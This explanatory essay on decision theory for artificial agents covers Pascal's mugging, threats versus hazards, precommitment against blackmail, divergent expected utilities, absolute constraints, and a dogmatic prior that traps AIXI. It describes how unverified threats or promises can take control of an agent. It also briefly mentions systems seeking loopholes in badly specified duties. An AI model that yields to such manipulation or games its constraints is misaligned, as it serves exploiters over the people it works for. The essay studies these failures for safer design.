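# Why an artificial agent's decision theory must withstand small probabilities of strange penalties

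## The problem and the concepts it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the act with the highest total. The rule works well for ordinary choices under risk. But a large enough penalty can outweigh everything else in the sum, even when the agent has almost no reason to believe in the penalty, and this is a weakness in any artificial agent built on the rule.

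Suppose someone tells an artificial agent, without offering evidence, that it will lose 1,000,000 units unless it prints the word "heron" forty times. Printing the word achieves nothing in itself and would lose the agent 10 units. Whether the agent starts printing depends on a short calculation that needs a few terms.

Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the units above are units of utility. Probability measures how strongly the agent expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Evidence then raises or lowers those probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The speaker has proposed a penalty hypothesis, the claim that a penalty will follow unless the agent takes one particular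 act.

### When the agent complies

Let L be the loss and c the cost of the pointless act. Let p be the probability of the penalty if the agent refuses, and q the probability of the penalty if it complies. Leaving out whatever is the same either way:

Expected utility of refusing = −p × L

Expected utility of complying = −c − q × L

Complying comes out ahead when −c − qL is greater than −pL, which rearranges to:

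(p − q) × L > c

Suppose the agent puts the chance of the penalty at 0.0003 if it refuses and 0.0002 if it complies. With a penalty of 1,000,000, that difference of 0.0001 means refusing adds 100 to its expected loss. This exceeds the 10 it would lose by printing "heron" forty times, so it complies. It would do the same for any difference above 0.00001.

Only the difference between p and q matters. If the penalty is exactly as likely after compliance as after refusal, no loss is large enough to move the agent. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who threatens an astronomical number of lives unless he gets five dollars. A commenter under the post argued that the two probabilities are equal in this case, and compared the threat to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP. Typing them might, for all anyone knows, set off a disaster in some world beyond ours, but nobody avoids it,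 because nothing makes the disaster likelier if one types them than if one doesn't. Another commenter replied that a spoken threat does make the probabilities unequal, since people keep their word more often than chance would predict. People needn't be very honest for this reply to work, because in the heron case the agent would refuse only if p and q agreed to within one part in a hundred thousand, and there is no obvious reason why honest estimates of them should be so close.

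To derail an agent here means to get it into a state where a hypothesis with almost no evidence behind it determines what the agent does. Whoever can raise the hypothesis then controls the agent. The speaker in the heron case doesn't need the power to punish anybody. If 1,000,000 units are too few, the speaker can just as easily say 10,000,000.

In *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on the design of AI agents, Razdan applies the same algebra to promised rewards instead of penalties. An agent does not want to do X, but someone promises it a reward for doing X, and the agent gives the promise a tiny probability of being honest. The expected utility of X is that probability times the reward, minus the harm X does, so a big enough reward makes it positive. Razdan points out that this works on any pair of outcomes, because a large enough promise attached to the worse one will make the agent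 choose it. The agent then serves the exploiter's goals in practice, though it nominally keeps its own. Razdan's claim that the exploiter can "always" manage this is too strong, because the argument assumes that utility has no upper limit and that the agent's trust in the promise shrinks more slowly than the promised reward grows.

### Rare dangers that deserve attention

An agent should not ignore a loss just because it is improbable. A householder faces a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of a fire that would cost 400,000 units. Insurance costs 300 and would cover the loss. It lowers the probability of bearing the loss by 0.001, which reduces the expected loss by 400. Since 400 is more than 300, the householder buys the insurance, applying the same inequality that led the other agent to print.

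The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in where the numbers come from. Records of past fires support the figure of 0.001, and the insurer's record of paying claims supports the belief that insurance removes most of the loss. A neighbour cannot get the householder to spend another 300 by describing a more terrible fire. A good design has to preserve this sort of prudence, which rules out the crudest repair, ignoring all small probabilities.

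Razdan discusses this worry using the example of a nuclear meltdown, which an agent with a cut-off might disregard. He answers that most catastrophic risks lie far above his cut-off, which he ties to the chance that the agent's own reasoning has broken down (he suggests 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system). For the rest, separate safety analyses can use other thresholds. This protects the power station, but such a low cut-off does not help the agent in the heron case, where the difference of 0.0001 is a million times larger than 10⁻¹⁰.

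Loose use of Yudkowsky's term "Pascal's mugging" has blurred this distinction. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on the community blog LessWrong, separates the paradox in decision theory from the habit of applying the term to any argument with a low probability and huge stakes. A small chance of preventing a great disaster may be worth a lot of effort, but that depends on the evidence for the chance, however large the disaster.

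### The stakes, the prior and other agents

Large stakes can cause the problem. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, then for any fixed probability, however small, some loss is large enough to determine the agent's choice. A remedy has to change either the utilities or the way the agent combines them with very small probabilities, and it may do so without changing what the agent does in moderate cases. For example, an agent that cannot lose more than 2,000,000 units in any outcome will still print "heron" forty times.

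The 0.0001 can also come from the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with before it had any evidence on the matter. A lopsided prior can make an agent behave strangely even when nobody has told it anything. The agent may also never discover its mistake, because it would have to refuse to find out whether refusal brings a penalty. Fixing this requires changing the prior or the way the agent explores, and a limit on utility would not be enough.

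Threats from other agents pose a different problem, because the target's beliefs may be perfectly accurate. If a blackmailer really has a weapon, the victim has good reason to believe it, and an agent with a better prior would believe it sooner. The threatened harm doesn't have to be enormous, only worse for the victim than meeting the demand. The victim can instead hope to change the blackmailer's expectation that the threat will work.

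A hazard is a possible penalty whose probability does not depend on how the agent is disposed to respond to it. A flood is a hazard, because being willing to buy sandbags doesn't make a flood more likely. A threat is a conditional penalty that another agent sets up to change what its target does. Blackmail is an example, and blackmailers look for people who are likely to pay.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a pair of examples that fit the two words well. In both, an artificial agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher with its source code can predict its actions perfectly.

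In one example, the agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the agent 150 million dollars. The researcher learns whether the scandal is coming and sends the agent a message asking for 100 million dollars in two cases only, when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or when there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. The message explains all this. The scandal is a hazard because the agent's readiness to pay does not change how likely it is.

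Yet the inequality gives two answers, depending on how one reads the word "if". Once the message has arrived, paying would be a sure sign that there is no scandal, and refusing a sure sign that there is one. If p and q measure what the act is evidence for, p is 1, q is 0, and the agent should pay 100 million to avoid losing 150 million. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. If p and q measure what the act causes, they are equal and the agent should refuse.

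Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news, so it pays. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, so it refuses. An agent that would pay loses 100 million dollars in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and 150 million in the others, or about 100.2 million on average. An agent that would refuse loses only 0.6 million on average.

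The other example is a threat in the full sense. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least 150 million dollars. Once deployed, the virus will activate unless the agent pays 100 million dollars within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and will deploy it only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

When the virus is in place, paying prevents the loss, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. If the agent had been one that would refuse to pay, the researcher would not have deployed it.

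The inequality misses this because it compares acts once the threat already exists. Seeing what went wrong requires comparing policies. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it may meet; the LessWrong wiki page *Roko's basilisk* describes it as a mapping from observations to actions. The policy of paying costs the agent 100 million dollars, while the policy of refusing costs it nothing, provided the researcher predicts well and acts on the prediction. Against someone who deployed the virus without caring what the agent was likely to do, refusing would cost at least 50 million dollars more than paying.

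### Why AI researchers took up the problem

A person who hears the stranger's threat in *Pascal's Mugging* laughs and walks on. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He admitted that he could not say which internal rule told him this, and he worried that an AI would lack it. A chip runs its code without checking whether the code is reasonable, so an agent that strictly calculated complexities and probabilities would act on the result, whatever it was. The worry is strongest for machines that follow an explicit formula, which is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. A system that learns its habits from human examples might also learn to dismiss such threats, though that would have to be tested.

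The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe, gave a more general reason for wanting a worked-out decision theory. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), begins with the limits of testing. It cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This solution would never have appeared on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a search process can surprise its designers this much, good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence that a system more intelligent than people will behave well. Designers also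 need to know exactly what problem the system should solve, and why this system can be expected to solve it.

Soares and Fallenstein compare decision-making with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described ideal play as building a tree of possible moves and backtracking through it. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say why a practical shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein likewise want a procedure that picks out the best act in principle, even if no machine could run it, so that designers know what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate.

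The usual method, listing the available acts and working out what would happen after each, does not give them that. A deterministic program will take only one of its acts, so someone has to specify what "would happen" after the others. The two readings of "if" in the scandal example are two attempts to specify this. Soares and Fallenstein think that flawed methods of this kind may be powerful enough to support a very intelligent system, which could then systematically act badly even if its goals were good.

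The oscillator example supports only part of this, because it shows that tests can miss things, which would be a reason to want many kinds of theory. The blackmail examples better support the need for decision theory in particular, because the agent loses 100 million dollars despite having harmless goals and correct beliefs. These examples assume a perfect predictor, but Soares and Fallenstein answer that imperfect prediction can cause the same problem. They imagine programmers who know an agent's inner workings and predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

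The best-known statement that threats belong to this research programme comes from a discussion of Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Rob Bensinger wrote *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* to correct press coverage that treated the argument as something LessWrong's users believed. He pointed out that other users had promptly rejected it, but he defended the subject behind it. He wrote that how to formally define correct decision-making remains an important open question in philosophy and computer science, and that "formalizing precommitment is an important part of that question."

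Precommitment means fixing a future choice in advance and keeping to it even if breaking it later looks better. Bensinger asserts its importance more than he argues for it, and refers readers to other work, including *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The virus example shows why it matters, since the agent does well only if it has settled on refusing before the researcher decides and would still refuse when paying would lose it less than refusing. The designer of an artificial agent has to specify what this resolve consists of. According to LessWrong's wiki page, nobody has yet formally solved the problem of defining an equilibrium free of blackmail.

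## How a tiny probability can dominate an expected utility calculation

The stranger in Yudkowsky's thought experiment makes a claim that nobody can check, involving a number so large that it dominates the agent's expected utility calculation even if the claim has only a tiny probability of being true. Unlike the researcher with the computer virus, he doesn't need a real weapon or a good prediction of what the agent will do.

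### A threat and a promise

In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. For the stranger to have this power, our world would have to be a simulation on a much larger computer, and the stranger would have to be in touch with whoever runs it.

The stranger's number has four arrows, which are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Even this number, which is far smaller than the stranger's, has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

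Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that one should commit to God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Many objections to the wager are objections to infinite utility, so they don't apply to the mugging, in which every number is finite.

*Pascal's Mugging*, a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (*Analysis*, 2009), also shows this, but it uses a promise instead of a threat and numbers that a reader can multiply by hand. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and the mugger raises his offer. When Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents of 10 livres. Pascal sensibly replies that a man who might just possibly repay 100 livres is much less likely to repay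 20,000, which he probably doesn't have.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness, so his means no longer limit what he can promise. Before naming a figure, he asks how likely it is that he has these powers and would keep any promise he might make. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for his wallet. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

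Bostrom's Pascal has an unbounded utility function, meaning there is no limit to how good an outcome can be for him. He counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000. Agents with other goals can be exploited in the same way if the threat is changed to suit the goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone claims to control an infinitely large universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. The AI would give in even if it assigned the threat a probability of only 10⁻¹².

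The offer doesn't have to be spoken. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that any person in a stadium has some tiny chance of being like Bostrom's mugger. By this reasoning, Pascal should give strangers his wallet, but a stranger might also punish him for doing so. Once he counts possible punishments too, it is hard to see how the calculation will turn out.

The general principle, which Hájek and Jackson call fanaticism, is that for any finite good and any probability above zero, some larger finite good is valuable enough that having it with that probability is better than having the first for certain. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion people might be better than certainly saving 1,000 people from malaria. Many people find this absurd, but some philosophers accept it. Hájek and Jackson report that Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing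 that rejecting it has consequences that are even harder to accept.

### Why the stakes outgrow the improbability

The agent's prior determines whether a claim loses credibility at least as fast as its stakes grow.

Yudkowsky was thinking of an agent with a universal prior, which gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis and usually more to the simpler ones. Solomonoff induction, the best-known version, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis. A hypothesis of complexity k bits gets a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so every extra bit halves that probability. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, maximises expected reward under a prior of this kind, though no computer could run it exactly.

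The stranger's claim consists of a story and a number. The story is more complex than its few English words suggest, because a program would have to describe the outer computer, its operator and the stranger's link to both. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits. The story alone then reduces the probability to about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, but this reduction is the same however many victims the stranger names.

Specifying the number adds bits to the hypothesis's description. Thirty random digits have no description much shorter than the digits, which take about 100 bits. These bits divide the prior probability by about 10³⁰, which roughly offsets the size of the number. So for stakes of this sort, the prior probability falls about as fast as the stakes grow.

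Assigning lower probabilities to longer programs doesn't offset a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 victims, because a very short program can compute that number if it has enough time and memory. Suppose the program takes 200 bits, and adding a fifth arrow takes 10 more. The extra 10 bits divide the probability by 1,024, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this fraction gives a number that is, for practical purposes, still 3↑↑↑↑3.

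The prior assigns lower probability to longer programs, but ignores their running time and memory use. Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability for those too, but doubted that explanations become less likely because they take more computing. If the prior did penalize memory use, an agent might conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

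Being very sure that the stranger is lying doesn't help much either. A commenter under the post imagined someone who was 1 − 1/√N confident that the stranger was lying, where N, the number of victims, is 3↑↑↑3. The remaining 1/√N chance of N deaths still gives √N expected deaths. If paying removes even a small part of that expected loss, the agent should pay under the compliance inequality.

### When the sum has no value

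Pascal could have waited to hear the promise before naming a probability, and he could have trusted larger promises less. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue along these lines. In this version, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger delivers x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The expected gain is then always less than a millionth of a day of bliss, so no single promise is worth the wallet.

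The mugger then gets Pascal to add up the expected days from every promise the mugger might make. Pascal assigns a probability of 1/2ⁿ to the mugger promising n days, and the total comes to a few billionths of a day. Next, the mugger brings in his boss. If he promises n days, she will have 2ⁿ others silently promise Pascal the same n days. The factor 2ⁿ cancels the 1/2ⁿ, leaving a sum of terms n/(10⁶ × (n + 1,000)). These terms approach one millionth as n grows, so their sum is infinite. Pascal objects that the boss's story has only a 1 in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but dividing every term by 1,000 quadrillion still leaves an infinite total.

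When an act can bring losses as well as gains, its expected utility may be undefined. Suppose an agent considers an endless list of hypotheses about one act. Hypothesis n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and predicts a loss of 2ⁿ units if n is odd or a gain of 2ⁿ units if n is even. Each hypothesis then adds either −1 or +1 to the expected utility, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 and never settles on a value.

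| Hypothesis | Probability | Utility of the act | Probability × utility | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | −8 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | +16 | +1 | 0 |

The probabilities add up to 1, but the running total keeps alternating between −1 and 0. The total grows without limit if the agent adds two gains after every loss, and falls without limit if it adds two losses after every gain. Nothing about the hypotheses makes one order correct, so the act has no expected utility.

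Suppose a second act leaves the agent exactly 10 units worse off than the first under every hypothesis. The second act is worse, but its expected utility is also undefined, so the agent can't rank the acts by comparing totals. Hájek and Jackson mention a proposal to modify the theory so that it ranks two acts by the expected difference between them. Here the difference is −10, so the agent correctly prefers the first act. But if the odd-numbered hypotheses penalise only one act and the even-numbered ones penalise only the other, the differences form the same series as in the table, and the agent again can't rank the acts.

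A real machine would stop after finitely many hypotheses, so it would always get an answer. In the table, that answer is −1 or 0, depending on where the machine stops. If the stakes tripled from one hypothesis to the next instead of doubling, the total would always have the same sign as the last term. The least probable hypothesis on the list would then determine whether the act looked good or bad.

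These series diverge because someone chose the numbers to make them diverge. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that an agent with a universal prior and unbounded utility can't avoid the problem. In his model, the environment is an unknown function. The agent puts in a natural number, which represents its act, and gets a natural number back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering one that it has not tried. De Blanc assumes the following:

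- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits its observations so far.
- Every one of these functions has a positive probability, and a computable function sets a positive lower limit on how small that probability is. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is never less than that of some unbounded computable function.

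It follows that the series for the expected utility of the untried input does not converge.

The proof compares two rates of growth. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and let B(n) be the largest output that any program up to number n gives on the untried input, excluding programs that never finish. B is similar to the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to compute. For any computable function, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many values of n.

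For each program that finishes, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen. On the new input, the hypothesis predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The lower bounds on these hypotheses' probabilities are computable, so their reciprocals are too, and B is at least as large as those reciprocals infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore predict a utility whose absolute value is at least 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability, which gives each of them a term in the sum with an absolute value of at least 1. A series can converge only if its terms approach zero, so the expected utility series does not converge.

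In his last move before help arrives, Hiller and Hasan's Pascal lets his trust in the mugger fall exponentially as the promised payoff grows, which makes his sum finite. The mugger complains that he chose the new formula only to get that result. An agent that meets de Blanc's assumptions can't escape this way, because no computable rate of decline is fast enough. More evidence won't help either, since the troublesome hypotheses fit all past observations and differ only in their predictions about the future.

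A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and has to choose a policy. If the agent's utility is unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is unbounded below, the expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc concludes that such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

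The 2009 proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc admits that this is philosophically questionable, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares about the outside world, though its expected utility may still diverge. An agent can also avoid the problem by considering fewer hypotheses or by using the right kind of uncomputable utility function. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy, since it guarantees convergence.

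*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. This is compatible with de Blanc's result because a continuous utility function over an agent's histories must be bounded if the agent has only finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step.

### Whether opposite hypotheses cancel

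A natural reply to the mugger is that someone might just as well punish the agent for complying. This reply comes from the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which says that for every god who rewards belief there may be another who rewards disbelief. Yudkowsky accepts the objection when the stakes are infinite, because infinities are easy to treat as equal. But he argues that when the stakes are finite, the agent's choice will depend entirely on any tiny difference between the probabilities.

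Hiller and Hasan defend a "many muggers" version of the reply. In their view, the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to an unlikely reward for giving up the wallet, so that he overlooks equally unlikely rewards for keeping it. Another stranger might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. If every unlikely reward for giving up the wallet has a counterpart for keeping it, with the same size and probability, Pascal can ignore them all.

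This doesn't require Pascal to ignore all small probabilities. A car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better. Hiller and Hasan say the risk should count because the two chances are not symmetrical.

The mugger objects that he has at least given his word. Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. A fraud is more likely to want a wallet than someone with unlimited powers is, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. His testimony should therefore not make Pascal believe him more.

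That is a good reason to think the mugger is a fraud, but a much weaker reason to think the probabilities on the two sides are equal. With a cost of 10 units and a threatened loss of 10³⁰, those probabilities would have to agree to within 10⁻²⁹. Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to give one side a greater overall expected value than the other. But having no reason to think two quantities differ is not a reason to think they match to 29 decimal places. Hiller and Hasan also allow in their dialogue that Pascal may have to accept the offer if the two sides don't balance.

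For an agent with a complexity-based prior, the probabilities of "punish refusal" and "punish compliance" depend on the lengths of the programs that encode them. Suppose the shortest program for the first is 100 bits long and the shortest for the second is 101. The second hypothesis is then half as probable, and their probabilities differ by about 4 × 10⁻³¹. If the punishment is a loss of 10⁴⁰ units, this difference amounts to about 4 billion units of expected utility. Even if the two programs were equally long in one programming language, their lengths would probably differ in another.

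Two opposite hypotheses stay equally likely only until the agent learns something that favors one over the other. A spoken threat, for example, will usually make punishment for refusing more likely than the opposite.

The imbalance could also favor refusal. If the agent decides that a demand makes compliance more likely to bring disaster, it will refuse almost no matter what it loses by refusing. An exploiter who knows this can ask for the opposite of what he wants.

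Cancellation has a further problem when there are infinitely many possibilities. Hiller and Hasan let Pascal discard two infinite series if he can match their members one to one. Suppose acts A and B each have an endless list of remote rewards, and each reward adds 1 to its act's expected utility. If the agent matches each reward on A's list with the one in the same position on B's, the acts tie. But if it matches each reward on A's list with the next one on B's, so that A's first goes with B's second, B's first reward is left over and B comes out ahead by 1. The agent could avoid this by counting the acts as tied whenever a perfect matching exists, but then an extra certain gain of 1 for either act would make no difference.

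### Prohibitions with infinite weight

A designer can cause the same kind of failure without astronomical numbers. Suppose the designer wants an agent never to kill anyone, and so gives killing a utility of minus infinity. In the compliance inequality, this infinite loss outweighs any finite loss if refusing makes killing even slightly more likely than complying does.

First, an agent that gives killing infinite weight can no longer tell its acts apart. Hájek and Jackson explain in their discussion of Pascal's wager that infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God therefore has the same infinite expected utility as one who simply wagers. So does a person who will wager only if one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. The same problem arises for the agent because almost anything it does has some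 chance of killing someone, so careful driving and reckless driving both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

Infinite utilities also violate the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome. If killing is infinitely bad, no gamble between killing someone and curing two headaches is as good as curing one headache, because any risk of killing, however small, makes the gamble infinitely worse.

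A designer can avoid the ties by ranking acts lexically. The agent first compares the expected amount of killing from each act, and considers ordinary value only if those amounts are exactly equal. It then prefers a 10% chance of killing to a 90% chance. But a difference of 10⁻³⁰ in the risk of killing also outweighs any amount of good, and since exact ties are rare, the agent's other goals hardly ever affect its choice. Someone could therefore control the agent without citing a large number, for example by saying that its next message will set off a bomb unless it first prints "heron" forty times.

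*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) nevertheless argues that designers should give AI systems absolute constraints. If an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people, its goals are far more likely to have gone wrong than to match what its designers want. A firm prohibition would therefore prevent some of the worst results of badly chosen goals.

Barrington's model gives each act two scores: its expected value and its expected deontic weight, which measures how far the act can be expected to uphold or violate the agent's duties. Deontic weight comes first, but Barrington sees that a purely lexical rule would forbid any act with any risk of killing. So his agent rounds the expected deontic weight to the nearest multiple of a context-dependent number, and uses expected value to choose between acts whose rounded weights are equal.

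Suppose the agent rounds the expected number of people it will kill to the nearest tenth. A drive to the supermarket with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the agent may go if the trip is worth it. An act with the same chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 100, which does not round to zero. Barrington prefers this to rounding small probabilities down to zero, because an agent that did that would treat a small risk to one person the same as a small risk to a billion.

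An agent that rounds small probabilities down to zero could split an act that is certain to kill someone into many acts, each with a risk small enough to ignore. Barrington suggests that the agent could round more finely once it has taken some risk.

He then shows that such an agent can't be maximising expected value. In his example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber and knows that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, and not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do nothing.

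Barrington stipulates that a 1% risk of killing one person is acceptable, so it rounds to zero. If enough other people would die, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. Yet if he knew the loaded chamber was in position, his duty would forbid it, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. This violates the Sure Thing Principle, which says that if one ought to do something if a fact is true, and also if it is false, one ought to do it without knowing which. Anyone who maximises expected value obeys this principle, so no assignment of values can turn Ronnie's rule into expected value maximisation.

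Barrington also claims that absolutist agents can be rational. Standard arguments for maximising expected value show that an agent that doesn't maximise it can end up with a worse outcome than it could have had. He replies that an absolutist doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone, so it doesn't fail by its own standards when it gives up a better outcome to keep a duty.

Barrington also argues that training won't push such systems to drop their constraints. A designer could punish a system for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. Or one part of the system could propose acts while another vetoes those that are too risky. Both methods work only as well as the designer's measure of risk, and Barrington accepts that a system will look for loopholes in duties that its designers specify badly.

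A constraint of this kind limits what a mugger can get. No promise of happy days would persuade Barrington's agent to do something that was certain to kill someone. But when the rounded scores are equal, the agent chooses by ordinary expected value, so if its values are unbounded, it would still hand over a wallet or print "heron" forty times.

A large enough number can even let someone exploit an agent's constraint against killing. Suppose a speaker says that refusing his demand will cause the agent itself to kill 10²⁰ people, and the agent thinks that refusing raises the chance of this by 10⁻¹⁵. Refusing then adds 100,000 expected killings, which doesn't round to zero. If complying violates no duty, the agent will comply, whatever else it has to give up.

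## How a belief in punishment can stop a learning agent from testing it

An agent that starts out thinking a groundless penalty is likely may never test that belief, because it could only do so by taking the action it fears. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI, the idealised agent with a universal prior, can get stuck in this way. This can happen even when the stakes are small, so limiting the agent's utility would not be enough to prevent it, although a limit would stop the stranger in *Pascal's Mugging* from continually raising the stakes.

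### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. In this theory, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the agent's latest action and everything that happened before it. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one.

AIXI predicts using a universal mixture, which is an average of all the environments' predictions, weighted at first by its universal prior. After each step, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose only two environments remain, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and they assigned the latest event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.30 and 0.04, so the new weights are about 0.88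 and 0.12.

AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture, giving less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step ahead is multiplied by 0.9 and one two steps ahead by 0.81. The calculation includes what AIXI would learn from each action and how it could use that knowledge later. AIXI therefore explores whenever it expects to gain more reward from the knowledge than it loses by exploring.

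*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents may still do better in a particular environment. This guarantee is only as good as the prior, and there are many universal priors. Even a prior that favours short programs depends on the universal Turing machine that runs them (an abstract computer that can run any program and serves here as the programming language).

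The choice of universal Turing machine matters little in the long run for an agent that only predicts. Such an agent makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection against a bad choice of machine. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

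### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter take an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, and any computable policy, π, however bad. They define a penalising environment, ν, that copies ξ exactly as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 and keeps doing so forever, an outcome they call hell.

They combine the two into a new mixture, where ε is a small positive number of the designer's choosing:

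ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows, and only their ratio affects what AIXI does. ν has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and ξ has ε/(1 + ε), or about 99% and 1% if ε is 0.01. The new prior is still universal because it includes ξ, which gives every computable environment some positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to whatever "ideology" π is.

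Let V be the expected discounted reward of continuing with π, calculated under ξ and scaled so that receiving the highest possible reward forever is worth 1. By their Theorem 7, if the agent has followed π so far and V is greater than ε, the next action π prescribes is the only optimal action under ξ′.

The proof compares the value of continuing with π to the value of deviating from it. The environments ν and ξ behave identically if the agent continues, so continuing is worth at least V, which is more than ε. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore continues with π even if deviating would bring the highest possible reward forever under ξ. The theorem stops applying only when V falls to ε or below, when the agent has little to lose.

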